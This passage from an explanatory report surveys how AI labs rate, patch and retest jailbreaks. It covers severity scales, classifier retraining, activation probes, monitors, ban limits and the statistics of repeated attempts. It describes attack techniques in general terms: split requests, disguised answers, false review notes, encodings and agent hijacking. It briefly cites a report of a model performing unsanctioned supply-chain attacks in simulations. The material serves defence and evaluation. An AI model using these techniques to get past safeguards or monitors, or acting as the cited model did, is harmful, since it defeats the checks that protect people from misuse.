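Because the baseline moves, a jailbreak's rating can also fall without anyone fixing it. The release of a capable model with few safeguards could lower the score of jailbreaks in every other model. Some capable models already have few safeguards. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a test by the contractor Scale AI on 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16%. These figures measure how often models comply more than how skilled they are, so they don't show that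 the open model's answers would help an expert. If the answers would help, the scale gives a lab little reason to hurry to fix a jailbreak that unlocks the same material. Giving such jailbreaks low priority is a defensible use of limited staff, as long as someone rates old jailbreaks again when a more capable model comes out.

### Competing scales

CNAS proposed four axes in late June, shortly before Anthropic's draft. Three resemble Anthropic's. "Universality" is close to breadth, but also covers whether a jailbreak works outside hacking. "Unlocks" measures how dangerous the unlocked material is and whether people could already get it. "Diffusion" measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

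The fourth axis, "depth", has no direct counterpart in the CJS scale. It records whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out by itself. This is a useful addition because a serious cyberattack takes many exchanges. However, CNAS has no separate axis for how much prompting skill an attack requires, and no formula for combining its four axes.

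Other scales have different priorities. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a company that pays bounties for jailbreaks, gives a score from 0 to 10 based on how many models and vendors a technique affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the answers are. A weakness shared by several labs' models therefore ranks high, and one confined to a single product may be handled later. Scale AI's team recommends scoring the user's request separately from the model's answer. This lets testers count a refusal of a legitimate request as a failure, which is outside the CJS scale's purpose.

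None of these scales accounts for where a company has installed the model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. CVSS has the same weakness. The newsletter cites research finding that picking software flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone works about as well as picking them at random. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing its repair requirements for federal agencies on CVSS scores. Resilient Cyber favors a scale run by an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organization that is developing one for AI flaws in general. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project.

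The labs may be converging on their own scale. OpenAI said in September that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft.

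### Should a lab grade its own failures?

A lab has good reasons to rate a jailbreak itself. It can search its records for signs that anyone has used the technique, test variations against its safeguards and start working on a patch the same day. An outside reviewer would first need the prompts, access to the model and often a security clearance or a biologist's help.

The lab also has a reason to rate the jailbreak too low. Labs advertise how well their models withstand attack, and a confirmed universal jailbreak undermines that claim. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that labs' criteria are often secret and differ so much that a top-severity finding at one company may hardly matter at another. The Fable 5 case shows that officials may give little weight to a lab's own rating, though it doesn't prove that labs understate severity.

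CNAS proposes that two government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, receive jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack, test it on other companies' models and rate it. The rating would determine the response, which could range from an ordinary patch to identity checks for users or a complete shutdown. Testing across companies would be valuable because a single lab may never learn that a rival has the same problem. But it would take time, and a government with other grievances against a lab, as in the Fable 5 dispute, may have its own reasons to rate a jailbreak high.

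Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a clearinghouse outside both the labs and the government, modeled on CERT/CC, a center that has coordinated software fixes between researchers and companies since 1988. The clearinghouse would rate each report against a common standard, alert every affected lab and relevant government body at once, and publish how long each fix took. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, does part of this by sending reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Labs can choose whether to take part.

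Until such a body exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that labs publish their criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. Senior managers could overrule the expert, but each time they did so would be counted in published statistics. This seems the best of the available options because the lab can start work immediately, using its own rating, and an outsider can challenge the scores that a lab is most tempted to set too low, especially a zero for capability gain.

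### How quickly labs promise to respond

OpenAI has promised a rapid-response program that operates at all hours to investigate and address new jailbreaks, and Anthropic plans a round-the-clock team. Anthropic's bug bounty policy promises an acknowledgment within three business days, but that applies to software flaws. Promising to respond quickly also doesn't set a deadline for a fix, and the labs still decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

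In traditional software security, a researcher typically agrees to stay silent for a few months and may then publish, which gives the company a reason to finish the repair. The labs' bounty agreements remove that pressure because the silence has no end date. A fixed period could be shorter for jailbreaks than for software, since labs can often patch a classifier quickly. A fixed period would work less well for a jailbreak that exploits a basic ability of the model, because the jailbreak might still work when the period ended. The researcher could then publish a general description but keep the prompts secret, which would still put some pressure on the lab while giving attackers less to copy.

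## How is a safety filter retrained to block a new jailbreak?

To fix a jailbreak, a lab often starts with the safety classifier, a filter that is quicker and cheaper to retrain than the model itself. Labs publish few details about individual patches, including the one that brought back Fable 5, but researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have published the general method and tests of how well it works.

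### From one report to a new classifier

The lab first has to reproduce the attack, partly because the classifier may not be at fault. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports, from experience running Anthropic's filters, that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure can work as jailbreaks. If a configuration error lets some requests skip the classifier, engineers have to fix the error, because retraining the classifier won't help.

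If the classifier did check the attack but scored it too low, the lab needs examples to train on. It may have only one, and a classifier trained on a single prompt could learn to recognize little more than that prompt's wording. The lab therefore has a language model write many similar attacks, a step that *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) calls "jailbreak proliferation." The researchers give the language model one successful jailbreak and a different harmful request, then ask it to summarize the jailbreak's strategy and apply it to the new request. The generated prompts vary in quality. One was meant to request bomb-making instructions but instead requested instructions for building a device to warn a community of an emergency. If the lab labels many harmless prompts like this one as harmful, the classifier may learn to block innocent questions.

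The classifier also needs harmless examples, or it may learn to block anything that resembles the attack. Peng and colleagues matched their 5,000 to 6,000 attack prompts with an equal number of ordinary user requests. Harmless requests that look like the attack are especially useful. If a jailbreak hides a harmful request in a coding task, for instance, the training data should include plenty of normal coding tasks.

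Anthropic generates both kinds of example from a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution. Under one rule, the model should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the chemicals that an international treaty restricts most tightly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced this method, points out that staff can respond to a new threat by changing the rules and generating new data from them.

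According to *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), retraining a filter on old and new threats together is expensive, but training it only on the new threat can make it worse at detecting old ones. The paper proposes training a separate detector for each new threat and leaving the existing detectors unchanged. Developers then only have to update the router, which decides which detector checks a request.

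*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a small deployed classifier through six rounds of retraining, each starting with a confirmed problem. The experiments cover three jailbreak techniques and three kinds of harm that the classifier hadn't addressed. Each round starts training from the current classifier, which also serves as a judge when the system filters new examples. This saves human labor but makes the quality of each update depend partly on a classifier that has just failed.

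Before release, the lab chooses a threshold and tests the new classifier on attacks and harmless requests that weren't in its training data. It can then run a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scores live traffic without blocking anything. Anthropic ran its latest design this way for a month, starting on December 1, 2025, to measure how many real user requests it would have refused. After full release, staff must still watch for attacks that get through. Cunningham and colleagues also recommend regular red-teaming by people, which means attacking the system with permission to find its weaknesses. A filter checked only with automated tests may do well on a limited set of test cases and badly on anything else.

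### Choosing the threshold

Labs judge a classifier by its true positive rate, which is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests it flags. They want the first to be close to 100% and the second close to zero, but moving the threshold raises or lowers both.

Suppose a lab tests a classifier on 10 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests, and the classifier gives each one a score between 0 and 1. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

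| Threshold | Attacks flagged | True positive rate | Harmless requests flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 5 of 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 catches two more attacks and blocks four more harmless requests. Lowering it again to 0.5 catches only one more attack and blocks another 15 harmless requests. In real traffic, harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks, so even a tiny false positive rate affects many people.

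Retraining can improve one rate without worsening the other. If it raises the scores of two missed attacks above 0.9 and leaves the scores of harmless requests unchanged, the strictest threshold in the table catches eight attacks and still blocks only one harmless request. A lab could also raise the catch rate just by lowering the threshold, so researchers test whether retraining has helped by comparing how many attacks each classifier catches at a fixed false positive rate, often 0.1%.

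The lab should choose the threshold on held-out data, meaning examples it didn't use for training. Peng and colleagues instead used the training set to reset the threshold so that the system refused the same share of requests as before. Classifiers tend to do better on examples they have already seen, so a threshold chosen this way may block more harmless requests in practice than the lab expects.

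### How far a single example goes

Peng and colleagues tested how well a defense could adapt after seeing only a few successful attacks. Their benchmark used six published jailbreak strategies against OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open models, with a classifier screening the requests to each model. They showed each defense as little as one successful example per strategy, then measured the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that produce output judged harmful. The test included new attacks that used the same strategies and altered versions, such as the same trick with a different encoding.

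They compared five defenses, all of which used the automatically generated variants:

| Defense | How it works | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Trains the existing filter on the attacks and on harmless requests | Best on both original and altered attacks, with the smallest rise in refusals |
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match the attacks | Strong on the original attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
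| Simple statistical classifier | Converts prompts into lists of numbers and learns to separate attacks from harmless prompts | Also much weaker on altered attacks |
| Examples in the filter's prompt | Shows the filter the five known attacks most similar to each request | Held up better on altered attacks than the two methods above |
| Added reminder | Attaches text to the user's prompt that steers the model away from harmful answers | Sometimes did better on altered attacks than on the originals |

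Retraining the classifier from one example of each strategy cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on the original strategies and more than 15 on the altered ones. Of every 1,000 attempts that succeeded before, about four would still succeed with the original strategies and about 64 with the altered ones. The altered attacks were variations on the same six strategies, so the results on them don't show how the classifier would handle a completely new one.

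When the classifier was trained only on the observed attacks, about 12% of attempts succeeded across both sets of tests. Adding 1,000 generated variants per strategy cut that to about 1.3%. Using a stronger language model to write the variants also helped, but less consistently. With no variants, the added reminder did better than the retrained classifier, but it improved little as variants were added.

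The low refusal rate for harmless users is less certain. Peng and colleagues measured refusals on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations that was also the source of their harmless training examples. They acknowledge that this probably explains part of the low rate. A lab's own users might ask different questions, and the filter could block more of them.

Above all, the method assumes that someone notices the attack. In the benchmark, the defense gets its examples automatically, because the researchers assume that a lab can recognize a harmful answer after sending it. In practice, a lab needs effective monitoring or a person who reports the jailbreak, and at some companies that person may struggle to get a reply.

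Even if the lab notices the jailbreak, it has to release the fix before attackers do much damage. This is more realistic for a long cyberattack, which takes many exchanges, than for a request where one answer could cause serious harm. When one answer is enough, a repair that starts after the first success may be too late. Peng and colleagues say that relying only on rapid response may be inadequate for such threats.

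According to *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic already uses this method in its ASL-3 safeguards, but attackers could corrupt the retraining data by hiding instructions in the jailbreaks the system learns from. A lab that automates this process therefore has to check the generated examples as well as the original jailbreak report.

### How quickly a filter goes out of date

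Many published filters don't adapt at all. *DARWIN* (2026) lists well-known ones, including Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, that were trained on a fixed dataset and stay the same after release. Such a filter may work well at first but miss more attacks as people invent new ones.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this decline using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless requests came from WildChat. Most of the jailbreaks came from a website where users posted and voted on prompts, and the researchers used the vote counts to estimate which ones people would have been trying on a given day. The timeline is therefore partly simulated, though the prompts and the changes in their popularity are real.

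A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining the detector every week on new conversations labeled by people could reduce these misses, but this would be far too expensive for a service with many users.

Piet and colleagues instead let the detector label its own training data. After the first month, the current detector labels each week's conversations as attacks or harmless requests. The researchers treat these labels as correct, add the labeled conversations to the existing training data and retrain the detector. This works when jailbreaks change gradually, because the detector can still recognize a slightly altered attack, though with less confidence. Training on that attack prepares the detector for the next alteration.

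The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught over the whole test period, at two fixed false positive rates.

| Detector | 1% of harmless requests flagged | 0.1% of harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter setting, the fixed detector would miss about 42 of every 1,000 attacks, while each retrained detector would miss about three. The detector's own labels were as useful as human ones, and using them has no labeling cost after the first month.

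However, this approach depends on having enough human-labeled data at the start. When the researchers gave the detector only one week of human-labeled data and then retrained it monthly on its own labels, it caught 95.6% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, barely more than the 95.5% it caught without any retraining. To save money, they also tried retraining it on only the half of the data it was least sure about, but this left it slightly worse than the detector that was never retrained.

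Completely new attacks are a bigger problem. The researchers tried two automated attack methods that don't appear in their data. Among attacks that produced harmful answers, the self-trained detector caught only 10% from one method and 14% from the other. Worse, a detector that labels a new attack as harmless will then train on that mistake.

For these cases, Piet and colleagues built a second system that tests what a prompt does, not how it is worded. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it carries. It then combines the jailbreak with 10 other harmful requests and checks whether a model answers those too. The system caught 51% and 79% of the new attacks. It did worse than the self-trained detector on the older jailbreaks, so the researchers suggest using it mainly to alert human analysts. An analyst could then add the new attack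 to the detector's training data.

The study covers only human-written, single-message universal jailbreaks. It also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. Determined attackers do adapt, so the weekly update is best seen as a way to keep up with jailbreaks that spread publicly among ordinary users.

### When more examples don't help

Sometimes a filter misses an attack because it isn't given the information it needs. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers checked the user's request and the model's answer separately. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but Cunningham and colleagues found two types of attack that still got through. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless individually. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without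 the request.

Both tricks tend to make the model perform worse. On a test of graduate-level science questions, one such attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 49%, and another cut it to 32.3%. Because the gap between those two scores was so large, the researchers worried that attackers could find versions that did less damage to the model's abilities.

Anthropic responded with a new "exchange classifier" that reads the answer alongside the request, so a disguise has to work even when both are read together. Red-teamers then found high-risk vulnerabilities less than half as often per attempt. An attack counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer at least six of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the new classifier used 50% more computing power than the old pair.

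To reduce the cost, Anthropic put a much cheaper check in front of it. As a model writes, it produces long lists of numbers at each token, and these lists are its internal activity. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a is the model's internal activity, w and b are values learned in training, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

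A single word can push a simple probe's score too high, so the researchers average its scores over 16 tokens during training. The training labels also apply to whole conversations. A harmful conversation may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag those too. The researchers therefore give the most weight to the passages that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful.

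In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. In the shadow deployment, it sent the classifier about 5.5% of traffic. The probe can be this cautious because it doesn't block anything by itself. For the exchanges it sends, the system combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's and 45% on the classifier's. The combined score works better than either one alone because the probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes.

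Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions of the system:

| System | Computing cost (first version = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

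The evidence that the last version is safer is weaker than the evidence for its savings. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and made about 198,000 attempts, for rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. At the first version's rate, they would have found about four vulnerabilities in the same number of attempts, and at the third version's rate about two. With numbers this small, the last two versions could easily be equally strong. The researchers also mention that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the third version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

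The false positive figures also need care, because the size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from its original classifiers, which had a published rate of 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured their own implementation of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it, so Anthropic seems to have accepted a few more refusals in order to use far less computing power.

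### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI's two-stage monitor for GPT-5.6 differs from Anthropic's mainly in its first check, which looks for a sensitive topic, while Anthropic's probe looks for signs of harm. A topic check doesn't have to recognize a new jailbreak as long as the conversation is still visibly about a sensitive topic such as biology. It will also send many legitimate biology conversations to the slower model, which makes that model's judgment more important.

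Each model needs its own classifiers for internal activity, so a lab that updates a classifier for one model has to repeat the work for its others. OpenAI uses such classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, but not on Luna, the smallest model in the family. Anthropic's probe also has to be built separately for each model. A single update to a classifier that reads only text can protect several models.

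On a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI's full monitoring system flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology conversations and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity ones. The cybersecurity figure may be lower because attackers and defenders often make similar requests, though the two test sets may also differ in difficulty. OpenAI doesn't report a matching false positive rate, so these figures can't show whether its monitors are better than Anthropic's at separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

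OpenAI also describes one repair from start to finish. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It then tested the best one on a benchmark of software security tasks, where an attacker has to get past the safeguards across hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly affected the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. OpenAI then added more protections and reran the attack, and the success rate fell to zero.

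This shows that the repair stopped that particular attack. OpenAI also reproduces, fixes and retests jailbreaks that outsiders report. By launch, it had addressed the specific jailbreaks reported by the UK AI Security Institute, but the institute still expected more testing to find similar ones.

### Patching the filter or retraining the model

The main reason to patch the filter is speed. Piet and colleagues note that a lab can update a separate classifier much more often than a leading model. The lab can also try the new version on live traffic first and go back to the old one if it blocks too much. Patching the filter leaves the model's other behavior unchanged. A patch works best when the harmful requests share a feature that harmless ones lack, such as a rare subject or a recognizable disguise.

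A filter patch is less attractive when attackers and legitimate users ask for nearly the same thing. More training examples can't separate requests that look identical, so the filter blocks both, as happened with routine debugging after the Fable 5 patch. A filter may also be too simple to decode a disguised request that the main model can understand. For open-weight models, anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter, so any lasting protection has to be in the model itself.

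Retraining the model can sometimes improve safety and reduce unnecessary refusals at the same time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI had concentrated on classifiers and other system-level protections for GPT-5.6, then put more effort into training the model to refuse for Astra. But Astra was a new model with many other changes, and a lab can't build a new model every time someone reports a jailbreak.

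Retraining does not always improve a model's responses to both harmless and dangerous requests. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added training data on biology requests that earlier models had wrongly answered or wrongly refused. The share of harmless requests handled without unnecessary refusals rose from 91.7% for GPT-5.5 to 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of safe responses to the most dangerous requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%.

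The sensible order for most jailbreaks is to patch the filter first and use the same examples to train the next model.

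## Do the fixes hold against the next attack?

When a lab announces that it has fixed a jailbreak, it usually means that the reported prompt no longer works. Users may think that reworded versions also fail, or that attackers will have trouble finding a replacement. Each of these claims needs its own test. The lab can check the reported prompt just by rerunning it. Checking variants requires someone to alter the attack systematically and see whether any version gets through. Finding out whether new attacks have become harder to find requires skilled testers to look for one and record how long it takes them.

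After a fix, labs can often show that the reported prompts no longer work, and the most thorough recent tests also cover variants of those prompts. New attacks have become harder to find on the subjects labs protect most, but expert testers keep finding them.

### Stopping the reported attack

One of the fastest documented repairs followed a July 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found two security flaws. The flaws seemed useless to an attacker at first because other protections prevented their use. CAISI then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, which plants instructions in material the agent reads while it works. The combined attack succeeded about half the time and could have let an attacker control the systems the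 agent had access to in that session and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Unlike a typical jailbreak, CAISI's attack would have harmed the agent's own user. It was also easier to fix than most jailbreaks, because part of it relied on ordinary software vulnerabilities, which engineers can correct in the code, and blocking one step was enough to stop the whole attack. The case is good evidence that a lab can quickly stop a reported attack of this kind, but weak evidence about hijacking in general. OpenAI doesn't mention CAISI trying again after the fix.

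The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before the model's release in April 2026 and developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the jailbreak got prohibited output for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks that the model carried out by itself. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify that the final setup worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, based on AISI's own publication, gives the same account.

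OpenAI also reports that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its external red-teaming campaigns. Those campaigns were separate from AISI's test, so this result doesn't show whether AISI's jailbreak still worked. The configuration problem isn't evidence that the fix failed, either. But OpenAI released the model without outside confirmation that the fix stopped AISI's jailbreak, which had worked every time it was tested.

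The evidence for GPT-5.6 is somewhat better. After adding protections, OpenAI reran its own best automated attack, and the success rate fell from 10% to zero.

### How much a result of zero proves

An attack can fail every time in testing and still work occasionally. Suppose it really succeeds on a fraction p of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

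Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate that is still plausible. For small p, this is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 failed attempts in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 1,000, it could be as high as about 0.3%.

If OpenAI's retest covered 100 tasks, for example, zero successful attacks would rule out the old 10% success rate but not a rate of 2%. A drop to 2% would be a real improvement, but an attacker who made hundreds of attempts would still expect a few successes.

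The calculation also assumes that the attempts in the test resemble the ones attackers will make. None of the 30 public techniques tried on Fable 5 before its launch worked, but by the rule of three, up to about 10% of similar techniques might succeed. Public techniques are a poor guide to unpublished ones, because labs train their safeguards on the jailbreaks that circulate. If more public techniques were tested and failed, the 10% figure would fall, but the results would reveal little about unpublished ones.

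### Do variants fail too?

A lab can block one version of an attack or try to remove the weakness behind it, and Anthropic has done both. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers got past early classifiers by adding false notes, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the content. Anthropic patched that weakness. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations so that the classifiers didn't recognize them. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards to address the whole class of attack, because blocking one encoding would have left others open.

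Anthropic gives no success rates from before or after these changes, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Partial fixes are risky because an attacker can start from a variant that still works occasionally and improve it. In another of Anthropic's examples, testers built an automated system that refined a fairly ineffective jailbreak into an effective universal one.

Even after OpenAI's fixes, AISI expected people to find similar jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Anthropic's patch for Fable 5 is harder to judge, because its 99% block rate is weak evidence that it stops variants unless the test prompts differed widely.

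The most useful published test is OpenAI's own work on GPT-6 Astra, because it covered old attacks, variants and new attacks separately. OpenAI first reran previously reported cyber jailbreaks on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. None produced a result that counted as a success, and neither did systematic variations on established attacks. OpenAI then searched for new techniques and found some that got the model to help develop exploits. It added protections against these jailbreaks and is still testing those protections.

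In much of this testing, the attackers could read the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which makes their failures more convincing. But OpenAI doesn't say how many variations it tried, and an attack could count as a failure on the benchmark while still getting some prohibited help.

A patch can also block a request in one part of a product but not another, as happened with Grok in January 2026. Users of the social network X had been getting Grok to edit photos of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothing. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. X later announced that it had stopped Grok's account there from making such edits for anyone. Reuters reporters tested the new limits and found that the public account was producing far fewer of these images. But the separate Grok chatbot still made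 sexualized images from photos, even when the reporters said the people in them hadn't consented.

These users mostly didn't need a jailbreak, because the safeguards allowed what they asked for. But their case also shows why a lab that patches a jailbreak has to retest the attack everywhere it offers the model, including its apps, its website and the interface that other companies build on.

### Are new attacks harder to find?

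AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 is early evidence that repeated patching can make new attacks harder to find. Starting in May, AISI looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Whenever AISI found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and AISI attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week. Their work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

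AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. According to OpenAI, some led to changes in the product's code, some to changes in policy enforcement, and some to new classifier training. Several of the problems came from configuration mistakes rather than from classifiers failing to recognize harmful text. These mistakes let malicious material enter or leave the system without triggering any moderation.

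By the end, testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past the full system, and they set off many moderation flags while developing an attack. AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. These details come from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that OpenAI gave the institute deep access but refers readers to the labs' posts for the results. So does a statement from NIST (2025), the US standards agency that houses CAISI.

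In a December talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), Xander Davies of AISI compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about 10 minutes and the second in more than seven hours, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes as a 40-fold difference in expert effort. The comparison is rough, as Davies acknowledges. The team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes didn't include the time spent inventing it.

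The improvement was also uneven. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. Davies attributes the gains mainly to deliberate investment in safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak in a large competition that AISI helped run. A lab therefore can't expect the problem to shrink by itself as its models become more capable, or assume that biology safeguards will protect against fraud or hacking.

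AISI has broken every system it has tested. In its 2026 tests of cyber safeguards, jailbreaking GPT-5.5 took six hours. AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and OpenAI reports that they appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact.

Real attackers could need more or less time than AISI's testers did. The testers are unusually skilled and had help that outsiders lack, so most people would probably take longer. For GPT-5.6, they could see the exact policy wording, the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' decisions as they happened. But a criminal group could spend weeks on an attack, or buy one that somebody else had found.

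The strongest sign of progress since then comes from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI switched off the model's other safeguards and tested it on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Half of the prompts came from a program that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, so the test partly measured how well the model resisted unfamiliar attacks. The table shows the share of attacks that each model refused.

| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
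|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% |
| Biology, severe risk | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Violence, moderate risk | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% |
| Violence, severe risk | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% |

The gains on Astra are large, even allowing for the prompts' bias against earlier models. OpenAI also found an improvement against attackers that adapt over several messages. The gains were smaller on GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released less than three weeks later. It failed to refuse about one in five of the cyber attacks, compared with about one in 12 for Astra. Attackers who don't need the best model may therefore have an easier target in Sol.

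Private testers' results also improved. Four firms reported problems with GPT-5.6 that OpenAI addressed before launch. The four that tested Astra found no qualifying jailbreak, which had to get past the policies while leaving the model able to do the task. The two results aren't directly comparable because OpenAI described different criteria for each round.

Government testers haven't published a comparable check. The safeguards section of Astra's system card describes no round of testing by the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI did test the model before release, but its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) covers what the model tries to do on its own, and the testers had turned the cyber classifiers off. They also disabled the safeguards for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which measures hacking ability. AISI's list of posts,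 *Updates on AISI's work*, included no safeguard test of a Fable model as of late November 2026. For the newest models, the claim that new attacks are harder to find therefore depends mostly on tests that the labs ran or commissioned.

### What happens after 100 tries

A high block rate can be misleading if attackers can keep trying. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. If an attacker tries 100 times, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. The table shows how this chance grows with the number of attempts.

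| Tries | Chance of a success if 99% are blocked | Chance of a success if 99.9% are blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

If a fix cuts the share of attempts that succeed by 90%, an attacker needs about 10 times as many tries for the same chance of success.

Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either the defender or the attacker. If a classifier reliably recognizes a prompt, sending it 100 times is little better than sending it once. But a person who studies each failure and changes the prompt may improve their odds with every try. Once they find a version that works, it will probably work again, and they can share it with others.

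Account bans limit how many times an attacker can try. If a lab blocks 99% of attempts and bans an account after 10 blocked attempts, the attacker has only about a 10% chance of succeeding before the ban, and needs 10 accounts to make 100 attempts. Each ban also interrupts the attacker's learning and gives the lab a record of the attempts, which it can use to retrain its classifiers.

During the 2025 biology tests, OpenAI switched off bans for AISI so the testers could work faster. OpenAI argues that anyone else developing an attack would probably have triggered enough flags to lose their account. This is plausible, but the tests didn't measure it. Bans work less well against people who can easily get new accounts, or who develop an attack on another model and try it on the target only when it is nearly ready. They also do nothing about attempts that the classifiers don't flag.

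Bans are most useful when an attack takes many steps. Suppose a jailbreak gets past the safeguards on 90% of exchanges, and the attacker needs 50 exchanges to break into a network. If the exchanges are independent, the chance of completing all 50 without being blocked is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The attacker can retry a blocked step, but each retry risks a ban. Bans help less when one answer is enough to cause serious harm, because the attacker may get that answer before being banned.

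### Is patching worth the effort?

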